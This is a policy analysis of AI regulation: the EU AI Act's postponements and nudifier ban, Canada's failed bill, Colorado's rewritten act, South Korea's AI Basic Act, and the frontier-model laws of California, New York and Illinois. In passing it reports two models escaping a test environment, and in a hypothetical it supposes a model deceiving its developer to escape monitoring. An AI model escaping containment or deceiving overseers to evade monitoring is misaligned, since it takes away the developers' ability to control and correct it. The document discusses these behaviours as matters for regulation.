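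| Requirement | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| A national sandbox, where companies test AI under supervision | August 2026 | August 2027 |

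The amendment entered into force about eight months after it was proposed, compared with 39 months for the original Act. The EU can therefore change a comprehensive statute quickly when it faces a deadline. But the duties proposed in April 2021 for companies that sell hiring software will now apply more than six and a half years after that proposal.

Even then, the high-risk rules will apply to a system on the market before the new start date only if its design changes significantly after that date. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and never changes it significantly can keep selling identical copies without meeting the new requirements. However, suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The sixteen-month delay can thus create a much longer gap for products that companies rarely redesign,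 although most modern AI products change often.

As well as moving dates, lawmakers took machinery out of most of the Act and put it under the EU's separate, narrower machinery law, because the two sets of duties overlapped. The regulation calls this a "sectoral approach". The Commission must add equivalent AI safety requirements to the machinery law by August 2028. For products such as medical devices, lawmakers kept the Act in place but told the Commission to remove duties where another EU law already gives the same protection.

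The Omnibus did not change the dates for general-purpose models or the 10^25 threshold. The postponement therefore did not further delay the EU's response to frontier risks. It mainly affected ordinary uses of AI in work, finance and public services, which were the Act's original subject.

### A ban on "nudifier" apps

The most important new prohibition covers AI that creates child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Lawmakers added it after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

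The ban covers apps designed to undress people. A developer also breaks the rule if a general image generator can readily and repeatedly produce such images and lacks reasonable safeguards, so a company could not avoid the ban by advertising its product as a photo editor. A user breaks the rule only by using an AI system to make such images. The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoons and images that depict no identifiable person, or virtual fitting rooms that do not expose intimate parts.

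This ban is a narrow rule inside a broad law. The original Act's bans covered social scoring and manipulation but did not mention this practice, and its transparency rules would only have required creators to label a deepfake. Other laws, including criminal law, could still protect victims. The Commission had no power to add the ban itself, so Parliament and the Council had to legislate, as they would have for a separate statute on deepfakes.

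The EU took roughly eleven months to put a ban in force after the scandal made the problem urgent. The lag is much longer when measured from the technology's arrival, since an app called DeepNude was already making fake nudes from photographs of women in 2019. Narrow rules addressed this harm sooner. China had required consent for manipulating people's faces and voices since January 2023, almost four years before the European ban. But the EU's existing framework helped, because lawmakers could add a few paragraphs and rely on the Act's definitions, authorities and fines.

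### Did the revision only buy time?

Raposo argues that the EU "only bought (itself) more time". She attributes the Act's problems to its design, including unfinished standards, a shortage of qualified assessors and unclear divisions of responsibility between authorities. A company that could not comply in 2026 because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it when the new date arrives. She does support the nudifier ban, which she says "closes a real gap".

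The institutions gave practical reasons for the delay. According to the regulation, delays to standards and national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Parliament wanted to "prevent legal uncertainty", according to *AI Act* (2026), its press release on the vote. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added competitiveness and innovation. Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

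The case for delay is strongest for products that need an independent assessment. Many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline to name the authorities responsible for the Act. Hanane Taidi, who heads an association of testing and certification companies, told Euronews that assessment bodies could not officially start work under the Act until those authorities were named (*European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, 2025). Enforcing the original dates would have required some companies to obtain certificates from organisations that had no power to issue them.

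This justifies a delay but doesn't guarantee that the next deadline will work. The Commission first proposed linking the start of high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the Council made those dates fixed instead. Companies now know when the duties begin, but if the remaining standards are late again, the EU will again have to choose between starting before the system is ready and postponing. One standard had been published by October 2026, which is progress but not enough to show that Raposo was wrong.

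Critics who want stronger regulation object for a different reason. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* argues that the EU should have supplied guidance, resources and timely standards instead of reopening safeguards that had not yet applied. The European consumer organisation BEUC called the Commission's proposal deregulation that would benefit large technology companies almost exclusively. AlgorithmWatch has a fair point about evidence. No company had yet been subject to the high-risk duties, so nobody could know whether they worked or how much they cost in practice.

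The revision also added a ban, reduced some overlapping duties and gave the AI Office new powers, so saying it "only bought time" is slightly too harsh. But most of its changes to the high-risk rules concern timing, and the regulation's own explanation supports the prediction that comprehensive statutes will face pressure to postpone the duties they impose.

### The AI Office and its 36 evaluators

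Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and request access to them. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff just before these powers began, days after OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment.

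The Omnibus gave the office sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model or by a company in the same corporate group. It also gave the office oversight of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, runs on OpenAI's own models, so the office would supervise both. If an unrelated start-up built a study app on the same models, a national authority would normally supervise the app. Police, border agencies, courts and banks also generally remain under national supervision.

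For these systems, officials can enter a company's European premises, copy records, question staff and order access to the software. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the office to act, and the office must answer within four months.

Whether 36 evaluators are enough depends on how many companies they must watch closely. With five to ten American frontier developers, as Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate, there would be about four to seven evaluators per company, before counting any Chinese or European developers. That might be enough to check safety documents and commission outside tests, but it is a small team for testing new models independently when several companies release them within weeks of one another.

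Lawmakers recognised the problem, and the regulation now requires that the AI Office receive "adequate resources". Its preamble calls for enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise. The office can also recover the costs of supervision from companies that break the rules on AI systems. But the resources requirement applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the office still has to compete for money and posts in the EU's ordinary budget negotiations.

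## Broad AI statutes in Canada, Colorado and South Korea

Canada, South Korea and the US state of Colorado have also each tried to regulate AI with one broad statute. Canada's bill died in Parliament. Colorado's legislature replaced its act before the duties took effect. South Korea's act is in force, although the government has suspended most fines until at least January 2027.

### Canada's bill left its main term undefined

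The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, five and a half months before ChatGPT launched. It was the third part of Bill C-27, which would also have replaced the country's privacy law for businesses. Companies would have had to assess "high-impact" AI systems for risks of harm and bias, reduce those risks and publish a description of each system. The most serious offences could have brought a fine of C$25 million or 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever was higher.

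The bill did not define a high-impact system. The cabinet would have set the criteria by regulation after Parliament passed the bill, and the government expected that work to take about two more years.

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act left the definition of "high-impact" AI systems to regulations, which would have let the government update the law without returning to Parliament. But members of Parliament had to vote on large fines without knowing which companies might pay them. Companies could not tell whether the bill would cover them, and civil society groups could not tell whom it would protect. Critics also objected that the official enforcing the act would work under the industry minister, whose job included promoting Canadian AI.

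In November 2023, the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that would have supplied the missing definition of a high-impact system by listing seven classes, including systems used in hiring, health care and policing. The amendments also added duties for developers of general-purpose systems. These duties were proposed 12 months after ChatGPT's release, compared with 6.5 months for the European Parliament's equivalent. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* classifies the Canadian bill as a hybrid, like the laws of the EU and Brazil, because it targeted both particular uses and a technology.

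The committee examining the bill now had to study a largely new law alongside a contested privacy reform. It had not finished when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and ended the parliamentary session on 6 January 2025, which killed the bill. This was partly bad luck, since Trudeau did not resign over AI. But the bill had already spent almost 31 months in Parliament, and a shorter bill on one use of AI might have passed in that time.

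Canada still has no comprehensive AI statute. General laws on privacy, human rights and consumer protection apply to companies that use AI, and some provinces have added narrow rules. Since September 2023, Quebec has required businesses to tell people when a decision about them is fully automated. Since January 2026, Ontario has required larger employers to disclose in job advertisements that they use AI to screen applicants.

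Canada relies on voluntary measures for the most capable models. The government published a code of conduct for generative AI in 2023 and has set up an institute to study advanced models. Its 2026 strategy, "AI for All", promises to expand the institute. Schwab and colleagues found that the institute has no enforcement powers and that Canada does not require the reporting of serious incidents involving general-purpose AI. A Canadian expert they interviewed thought the code carried little weight because major frontier developers had not signed it. The expert did not expect Canada to adopt broad regulation, since the government's priority was to commercialise AI.

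### Colorado passed its law in weeks and argued about it for two years

Colorado's legislators introduced Senate Bill 24-205 in April 2024, and Governor Jared Polis signed it about five weeks later, on 17 May. This is evidence against the prediction that broad statutes take longer to pass than narrow ones. But according to the National Law Review, Polis expressed concerns about the law at the time and called for revisions before it took effect. Colorado therefore had much of the same debate that delayed Canada's bill, but after its legislature had voted.

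The act covered "high-risk" AI systems, which the law firm Alston & Bird describes as AI that makes, or is a "substantial factor" in making, important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Companies had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful disadvantage to people because of characteristics such as race, age or disability. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry feared the requirements would cause companies to avoid doing business in the state.

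Colorado legislators tried to amend the state's AI act for two years, across three sessions, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Until 2026, their main change was to postpone the start date from February to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's xAI then challenged the law in federal court. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that the court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. The state's attorney general also promised not to enforce the law that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

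On 14 May, Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could still delay it.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | AI that is a substantial factor in an important decision about a person | Any technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" such a decision |
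| Duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Impact assessments | Required | Not required |
| Rights after an unfavourable decision | Explanation, correction of wrong data, human appeal where technically feasible | Explanation, correction of wrong data, human review where commercially reasonable |
| Telling people they are talking to AI | Required unless obvious | Not required |
| Small businesses that use the technology | Partly exempt | No general exemption |
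| Start date | February 2026, then June 2026 | January 2027 |

The biggest loss for the public is the duty to prevent discrimination. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that legislators removed it. Companies must still obey Colorado's ordinary anti-discrimination law, but that law mostly applies after harm has occurred.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires landlords who use software to score applicants to tell them that the software plays a part in the decision. A landlord who rejects an applicant has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's role in it. The applicant can then ask to correct wrong data and have a trained person reconsider the decision. That person must have the authority to overrule the software and may not simply accept its output.

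Legislators also replaced "artificial intelligence" with "automated decision-making technology", which can include a simple scoring formula as well as a large language model. Technology-neutral terms like this are hard to limit. Almost all software "uses computation", so legislators had to exclude 14 kinds of technology by name, including calculators, firewalls and spell-checkers.

General chatbots are also exempt if nobody intends to use them for important decisions and their usage policy prohibits such use. An employer who used a chatbot to rank job applicants would probably lose this exemption.

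The new act covers seven areas of life, but each only in part. In health care, hospitals subject to the main federal health-privacy law are exempt from most duties unless they are hiring staff or deciding which patients get financial help. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate rules on insurance algorithms count as complying with the act in their insurance business. Lenders that send a federal notice when they refuse credit can use that notice to meet the new duty if it contains the required information. These provisions leave some gaps, but they reduce the conflicts between rules that Ruhl and Salzman warned about.

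Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature added $46,190 for this work in the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. That would be a small addition even for a much narrower law. The attorney general also has until 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin, to write rules explaining the required disclosures, so companies could receive the final details with no time to prepare.

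Neither version addresses frontier risks. Both apply only to decisions about an individual person, such as whether to offer them a job or a loan, so they would not cover using a model to design a weapon or attack a power grid. The 2026 act covers AI agents only when they influence such decisions.

Colorado repealed its 2024 act outright, contrary to the prediction that legislatures rarely do so. Companies did not yet have to comply with the act and nobody had used the rights it created, so it had gained few defenders.

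### South Korea's high-impact and high-performance AI

Like Canada's bill, an earlier South Korean AI bill never became law. It lapsed in May 2024, when the National Assembly's term ended. The next assembly merged 19 bills into one and passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, only seven months into its term. The act took effect on 22 January 2026.

Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, describes three regulated categories. The first, high-impact AI, depends on how a company uses a system and covers systems that could significantly affect people's rights or safety in fields such as energy, transport and finance. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists duties that include explaining the system's results, providing human oversight and keeping records of safety measures. Companies must also make efforts to assess the effects on fundamental rights.

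A model counts as high-performance AI because of its abilities, whatever its use, and its developers have safety duties that resemble the EU's rules for models with systemic risk. A very capable system can fall into both categories if a company uses it for something sensitive.

The act's remaining category is generative AI. Companies must visibly label deepfakes and other content that people could mistake for real, but they can mark other generated content invisibly in the file's metadata.

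The government set the computation threshold at 10^26 operations in an enforcement decree, a detailed regulation issued under the act, rather than in the act itself. Some English accounts wrongly describe this figure as operations per second. Schwab and colleagues point out that crossing the threshold is only one of three conditions. The model must also be among the most advanced of its time and pose a sufficiently severe risk.

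A model must meet all three conditions to fall into the category, and in January 2026 the government believed that no existing model anywhere did. Computation alone probably does not explain this, because the research group Epoch AI had already estimated that xAI used more than 10^26 operations to train Grok 4. Officials also said that no Korean service yet counted as high-impact, though highly autonomous cars might in future. When the act took effect, the government therefore knew of no one to whom its main safety duties applied.

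The EU's threshold is ten times lower and has no extra conditions, so a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations would be presumed to have systemic risk in the EU but would fall outside the Korean category. The EU's duties on such models had already applied for more than five months, although Korean officials called their own frontier safety duties a world first. Schwab and colleagues also found that the Korean act names no catastrophic risk, such as help with weapons or loss of control. Its general duty to manage risk could still cover these risks, but a developer would have to work out which ones to test for.

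### What Korea gained and lost by using a decree

Leaving the details to a decree helped South Korea pass its act quickly. Legislators could agree that safety duties should apply to the most powerful models without agreeing on which models those were. The government can now change the threshold for these models by amending the decree, without a vote in the assembly. It can also adjust some of the act's limits this way. For example, the act exempts AI used solely for national defence or security, and the decree specifies what that includes.

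This flexibility left companies uncertain. Eichen writes in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that the act offers "scant detail" on its duties or on which companies in the supply chain must meet them. The Ministry of Science and ICT planned to publish a draft decree by June 2025 but missed that deadline. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* dates the draft to 8 September, more than eight months after the act passed and four and a half months before it took effect.

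The formal comment period on the draft decree ran from 12 November to 22 December. Two days later, the ministry announced that it would keep the decree largely as drafted, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025). The day before the act took effect, Yoo (2026) complained in *Why South Korea's AI Basic Act looks unfinished on day one* that the government had not released key decrees and guidelines in advance. Some important details are now in guidelines that are not legally binding, so a company could follow them and still lose a dispute about what the act means.

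*South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), an analysis for the Stimson Center, an American think tank, cites a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups in which 98% did not feel ready to comply. The survey came from a start-up association whose members had an interest in delay, but companies could hardly prepare for a decree they had not seen in final form. In July 2026, six months after the duties began, Lee still considered the definition of high-impact AI unclear.

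The decree made the act quicker to pass, but South Korea was still slower than the EU overall. South Korea's duties on generative AI became binding about 38 months after ChatGPT's launch, compared with 32 months for the EU's duties on general-purpose models. The EU had started earlier and was already negotiating a draft law when ChatGPT appeared.

Fines will not normally begin before January 2027, almost 50 months after ChatGPT's release, because the ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year. Until then, officials will mostly give advice instead of investigating. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, notes an exception for serious social harm, such as loss of life or human rights violations. Officials have said they may extend the grace period, depending on international standards and market conditions.

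The grace period is a reasonable response to a decree that arrived so late, but it creates a new gap because companies now have duties they have little reason to fear breaching. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* reports that the ministry wanted an effect "identical to a regulatory moratorium". Even after the period ends, the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which a large developer would barely notice.

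South Korea also needs narrow rules alongside its broad one. Lee gives the example of the Grok scandal. The AI Basic Act would require a label on a fake sexual image but would not stop anyone from making one. A separate criminal law sets a prison term of up to five years for making sexual deepfakes to distribute them, and another law bans election deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote.

### How twenty jurisdictions regulate models built elsewhere

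Three cases are too few to show whether broad laws usually struggle. The August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues covers twenty jurisdictions, including Canada, South Korea and the EU.

The researchers looked for provisions on general-purpose AI in laws, official guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026. They counted provisions that required or recommended any of four things:

- assessing large-scale risks
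- testing models or checking claims about them
- prohibiting certain uses or abilities, or watching for breaches
- reporting serious incidents

The team took each provision from the original legal text, often with help from an AI model, and a researcher checked every entry. Outside experts then reviewed the results for each jurisdiction. If a full search found nothing in one of the four areas, the team recorded the absence to distinguish it from an area that had not been searched. They found 101 instruments containing 382 relevant provisions.

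Ten jurisdictions regulate general-purpose AI partly through rules for particular sectors, such as finance or elections. Nine rely only on instruments written specifically for AI, and South Africa has no relevant instrument. These groups don't match exactly the division between narrow rules and one comprehensive law. South Korea has a comprehensive statute, but it is in the first group because its financial authorities have also issued AI guidelines. Canada is in the second group, though its main instruments include a voluntary code.

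Of the 85 binding provisions, the EU has 26, Brazil 18, the United Kingdom 12 and South Korea 8. At the national level, half of the jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own, though EU law binds two of them, France and Germany.

Sector rules have a practical advantage because regulators can use existing powers over companies they already know. Schwab and colleagues classed 15 of the 21 financial provisions as enforceable in practice, although none comes from a statute. A bank that ignores its regulator's guidance can expect questions at the next inspection. But financial regulators supervise banks and insurers, not the companies that train AI models. Similarly, all 12 of the UK's binding provisions are in two laws, on online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on developers of general-purpose models.

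A sector rule can also leave a gap because only certain events trigger it. If a bank has to report data breaches and suspicious payments, it may not have to report a dangerous AI failure that causes neither.

By contrast, only the EU and South Korea, which both have comprehensive statutes, legally require model developers across the whole economy to assess large-scale risks. This is the study's strongest evidence for the broad approach to frontier risks. But a broad statute is not enough by itself, since Colorado's does not cover these risks. A narrow law aimed at frontier developers could also impose the same duties.

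The study's four areas come partly from the AI Act, so the EU was likely to look the most complete. The researchers chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the results may not apply to other countries. They also measured legal texts instead of what companies do. Japan has no binding provisions, but an expert told the researchers that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

### Why broad bills attract so many opponents

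Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted comprehensive AI bills that would place binding duties on developers, but none had passed by July 2026. Brazil's bill had been before its legislature for more than three years. In that time, Brazil brought into force three narrower sets of rules, on crime, the courts and elections.

An expert told Schwab and colleagues that academics, companies and civil society groups in Chile had all opposed the government's text of the AI bill at public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported the bill either.

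A rule on companion chatbots mainly concerns the companies that make them and people worried about their users. A broad bill gives banks, hospitals, employers and software companies their own reasons to object, while consumer groups may oppose it as too weak. All of them want to know before the vote what the central terms mean. They have to prepare for the worst interpretation if the bill leaves those terms open, as Canada's did, but a bill that defines them, as Colorado's did, lets the companies it covers estimate their costs and organise against it.

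South Korea also left its central terms open, yet its act passed, probably in part because companies had less to fear. Lee reports that Korean lawmakers describe 80–90% of the act as promoting the industry, and its maximum fine is tiny compared with the C$25 million or more in Canada's bill. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, still objected in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) that the act's broad definitions cover ordinary tools and that companies face too much reporting. Civil society groups complain that the act does too little to protect people.

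Delay can also be a sign that legislators are doing their job. Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* calls the new act the result of "years of work", and Taft describes several years of negotiation between consumer advocates and people worried about the cost to business. If Colorado had enforced its first version on time, companies would have spent money on assessments that the legislature later decided were unnecessary. In Canada, the delay at least produced a list of high-impact systems that the original bill lacked.

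Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister in South Korea, defends the opposite approach of passing a law first and improving it later. He told reporters that the act was imperfect and that "it passed because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going".

Deliberation only partly explains why Colorado replaced its AI Act. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also cites the Trump administration's efforts to displace state AI laws and the EU's postponement of its own high-risk duties. The lawsuit and the court order added pressure in the weeks before the vote. A legislature that rewrites a law under threat may remove useful duties along with bad ones, and nobody had yet tested in practice the duty to prevent discrimination.

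Waiting for a better law is also easier to justify for hiring software than for frontier models. Employers were using software to sort job applicants long before ChatGPT and will probably still be doing so when Colorado's act takes effect, so a law that arrives two years late can still help most future applicants. Frontier developers may release several generations of models in those two years. Canada debated its bill for 31 months and ended up with no binding safety duties on frontier models.

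## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

In February 2024, while Canada's Parliament was still debating its broad bill, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, which covered only the most powerful models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Wiener's second, less demanding bill, SB 53, has applied to developers since 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have copied most of it into laws that take effect on 1 January 2027.

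### Why Newsom vetoed the first bill

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and ensure it could fully shut the model down. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. Outside auditors would have checked its compliance every year. If a violation caused harm, the attorney general could have sought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the training computation, so the maximum fine for any covered model would have exceeded $10 million.

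The bill would also have let a state agency change the computation threshold by regulation. A new board would have had to approve such regulations before they took effect, according to the bill's digest on LegiPlex, a legislation tracker.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost. He argued that a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous, so the law might give the public a false sense of security. He also said the bill ignored where people used a model and would have applied strict standards even to a large model's simplest functions. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology trade association CCIA, summarises his view that the bill was "too broadly written" and not properly based on risk.

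Newsom's point about small models was sound, and OpenAI had released o1-mini only weeks earlier. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same computation threshold as the bill he vetoed, and it too ignores where people use a model. The main difference is that SB 53 imposes much lighter duties.

SB 53 is "much narrower than its predecessor", SB 1047, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. It dropped the shutdown requirement, the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, the compulsory audits and the largest fines. It also left out liability for developers, which the Carnegie Endowment counted among the most controversial parts of SB 1047. SB 53 extended the deadline for reporting an incident from 72 hours to 15 days.

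Between the two bills, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025, favouring public disclosure, independent checks, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. Their advice mattered outside California because 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies were in the state, according to a release from the Governor of California (2025). Wiener rewrote SB 53 in July to follow the report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

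Wiener introduced his first bill 14 months after ChatGPT's launch, but binding duties took effect in California only 37 months after the launch, five months later than in the EU. California could penalise violations from the same day, whereas EU fines started 44 months after the launch. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, most of its duties would have begun in January 2025, so his veto delayed binding duties by about a year. This timeline gives only modest support to the prediction that narrow rules arrive sooner. A law covering a handful of companies can meet as much opposition as one covering thousands if those companies are rich and the duties are heavy.

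### How "trust but verify" works

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, how the academics' "trust but verify" approach works under SB 53. California lets AI companies design their own safety practices because they hold much of the relevant expertise, but it requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators can use what they learn to write later rules. Singer and colleagues see this as a way out of the "evidence dilemma", because the state can act early without requiring methods that may turn out not to work.

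The report's writers know the law well, but some have a stake in it. One, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the state's group of academics and now works at Anthropic, which develops frontier models. Another has since joined the California agency that receives incident reports.

Large developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", the central document in this system. In it, the company explains how it decides that a model has dangerous abilities, which safeguards it then applies, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself.

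Suppose a company writes that it will not release any model able to guide a novice through making a nerve agent until outside experts have tested the model's safeguards. If it releases such a model without the tests, the attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53 even if nobody has been hurt. A company that had promised only to take appropriate precautions would be much harder to sue, so the law gives companies a reason to promise little. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that California still has to make.

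A developer that releases a new frontier model must also publish a short report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. Many companies already publish such information in a "system card", which the law accepts if it contains everything required.

Unlike China's rules, SB 53 also covers models that the public cannot use. A framework has to address the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model gets around human oversight. Large developers normally send a summary of their assessments of these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months. Employees who work on safety can report serious dangers to the authorities, and the company may not punish them for it.

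This design lets safety practices change without a new statute. A developer must review its framework at least once a year and can revise it at any time. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. But a company can also weaken its promises when a competitor pulls ahead, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

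California's SB 53 gives no agency a new power to test a model or inspect a laboratory, so officials depend mostly on what companies and their employees tell them. The state's first public summaries of incident reports and whistleblower reports are due on 1 January 2027, a year after the law's duties began.

### What New York and Illinois copied

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original bill, like SB 1047, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would also have barred developers from releasing some dangerous models.

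Governor Kathy Hochul thought this version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and they replaced much of it with text from California's law. She signed the new version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. As in Colorado, legislators rewrote an AI law before any company had to comply with it.

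Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's version of the law on 6 July 2026. Lawmakers estimated that the three states account for roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026, Capitol News Illinois).

The table compares SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

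| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
| "Large" developers | Group revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
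| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From January 2028 |
| Filing a statement of ownership and contacts | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Agency can add reporting duties by regulation | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
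| Law takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

AEI describes the three laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which matches their common core. New York and Illinois then restored some of what California had given up. California's SB 1047 also had a 72-hour deadline, and Illinois has brought back the yearly audit.

An Illinois auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents and publish a redacted copy of the findings within 30 days. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the act and has adequate internal controls. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether the developer's chosen safeguards are strong enough, so a developer that commits to weak safeguards could pass.

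New York put its new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office can write rules and demand further information, such as what a company learned from an incident. Large developers share the office's running costs, and Illinois charges similar fees. Such fees are a sensible way to help enforcement budgets keep up as the laws expand, but California's SB 53 has no equivalent.

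All three laws also limit civil penalties for missing reports and breaking commitments to large developers, those earning more than $500 million a year. A company with $400 million in revenue and a model above the computation threshold must report incidents, but the acts set no fine for failing to do so. The revenue threshold can also exclude young companies that use investors' money to build frontier models long before they earn that much.

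The definition of a "critical safety incident" is also narrow. Stealing a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make it work, counts only if somebody dies or is injured, or if a catastrophic risk has already caused harm. A developer might therefore have no duty under these laws to report a theft while there is still time to prevent harm. It is also unclear whether the definition covers an AI agent breaking into another company's systems without hurting anyone.

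### One developer in three states

A hypothetical developer in 2028 has $2 billion in revenue, a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and customers in all three states.

A company covered by all three laws can use most of the same paperwork for each. The laws list the same ten topics for a safety framework, so the company can publish one document for all three states. New York requires the framework to describe the company's practices "in detail", so the company should write to that standard and use the same text in California and Illinois. It can also use one report on each new model, provided the risk summaries are machine-readable, as Illinois requires.

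The company must also file separate ownership statements in New York and Illinois, pay a share of both regulators' costs, hire an auditor for Illinois, and send its internal risk summaries to three agencies.

Suppose a company's engineers learn that a model has deceived the company to escape monitoring, in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. The company has 72 hours to notify New York's office and two authorities in Illinois, the emergency management agency and the attorney general. It has 15 days to notify California's Office of Emergency Services. In practice, the company would probably send all four the same report within 72 hours and correct it later, which all three laws allow.

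If the company breaks a promise in its framework and all three states sue, the combined penalties could reach $3 million for a first violation and $7 million for a later one, or 0.15% and 0.35% of its revenue. The EU could fine the same company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $60 million, for breaching the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

A company can currently comply with all three laws without breaking any of them. Following the strictest version of a requirement usually satisfies the others, so the conflicts Ruhl and Salzman feared, in which complying with one rule makes it harder to comply with another, have not yet appeared.

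Differences among the three state laws could appear if the federal government created its own incident reporting system. California and New York could then accept federal reports in place of state ones, though New York would still ask for copies. Illinois would accept the federal system only if that system also required independent audits at least as strict as the state's. A company could then use the federal system to satisfy the whole Illinois act, but in California and New York it would replace only the duty to report incidents.

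Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests passing confidential safety reports between states through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would spare developers some repeated filing only if each state agreed to accept a report filed with another.

### How California reviews its definitions

The first of the yearly reviews that SB 53 requires from California's Department of Technology is due by 1 January 2027. The reviews cover three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department has to consider:

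- the thresholds in international standards and federal law
- the views of companies, academics, government bodies and open-source developers
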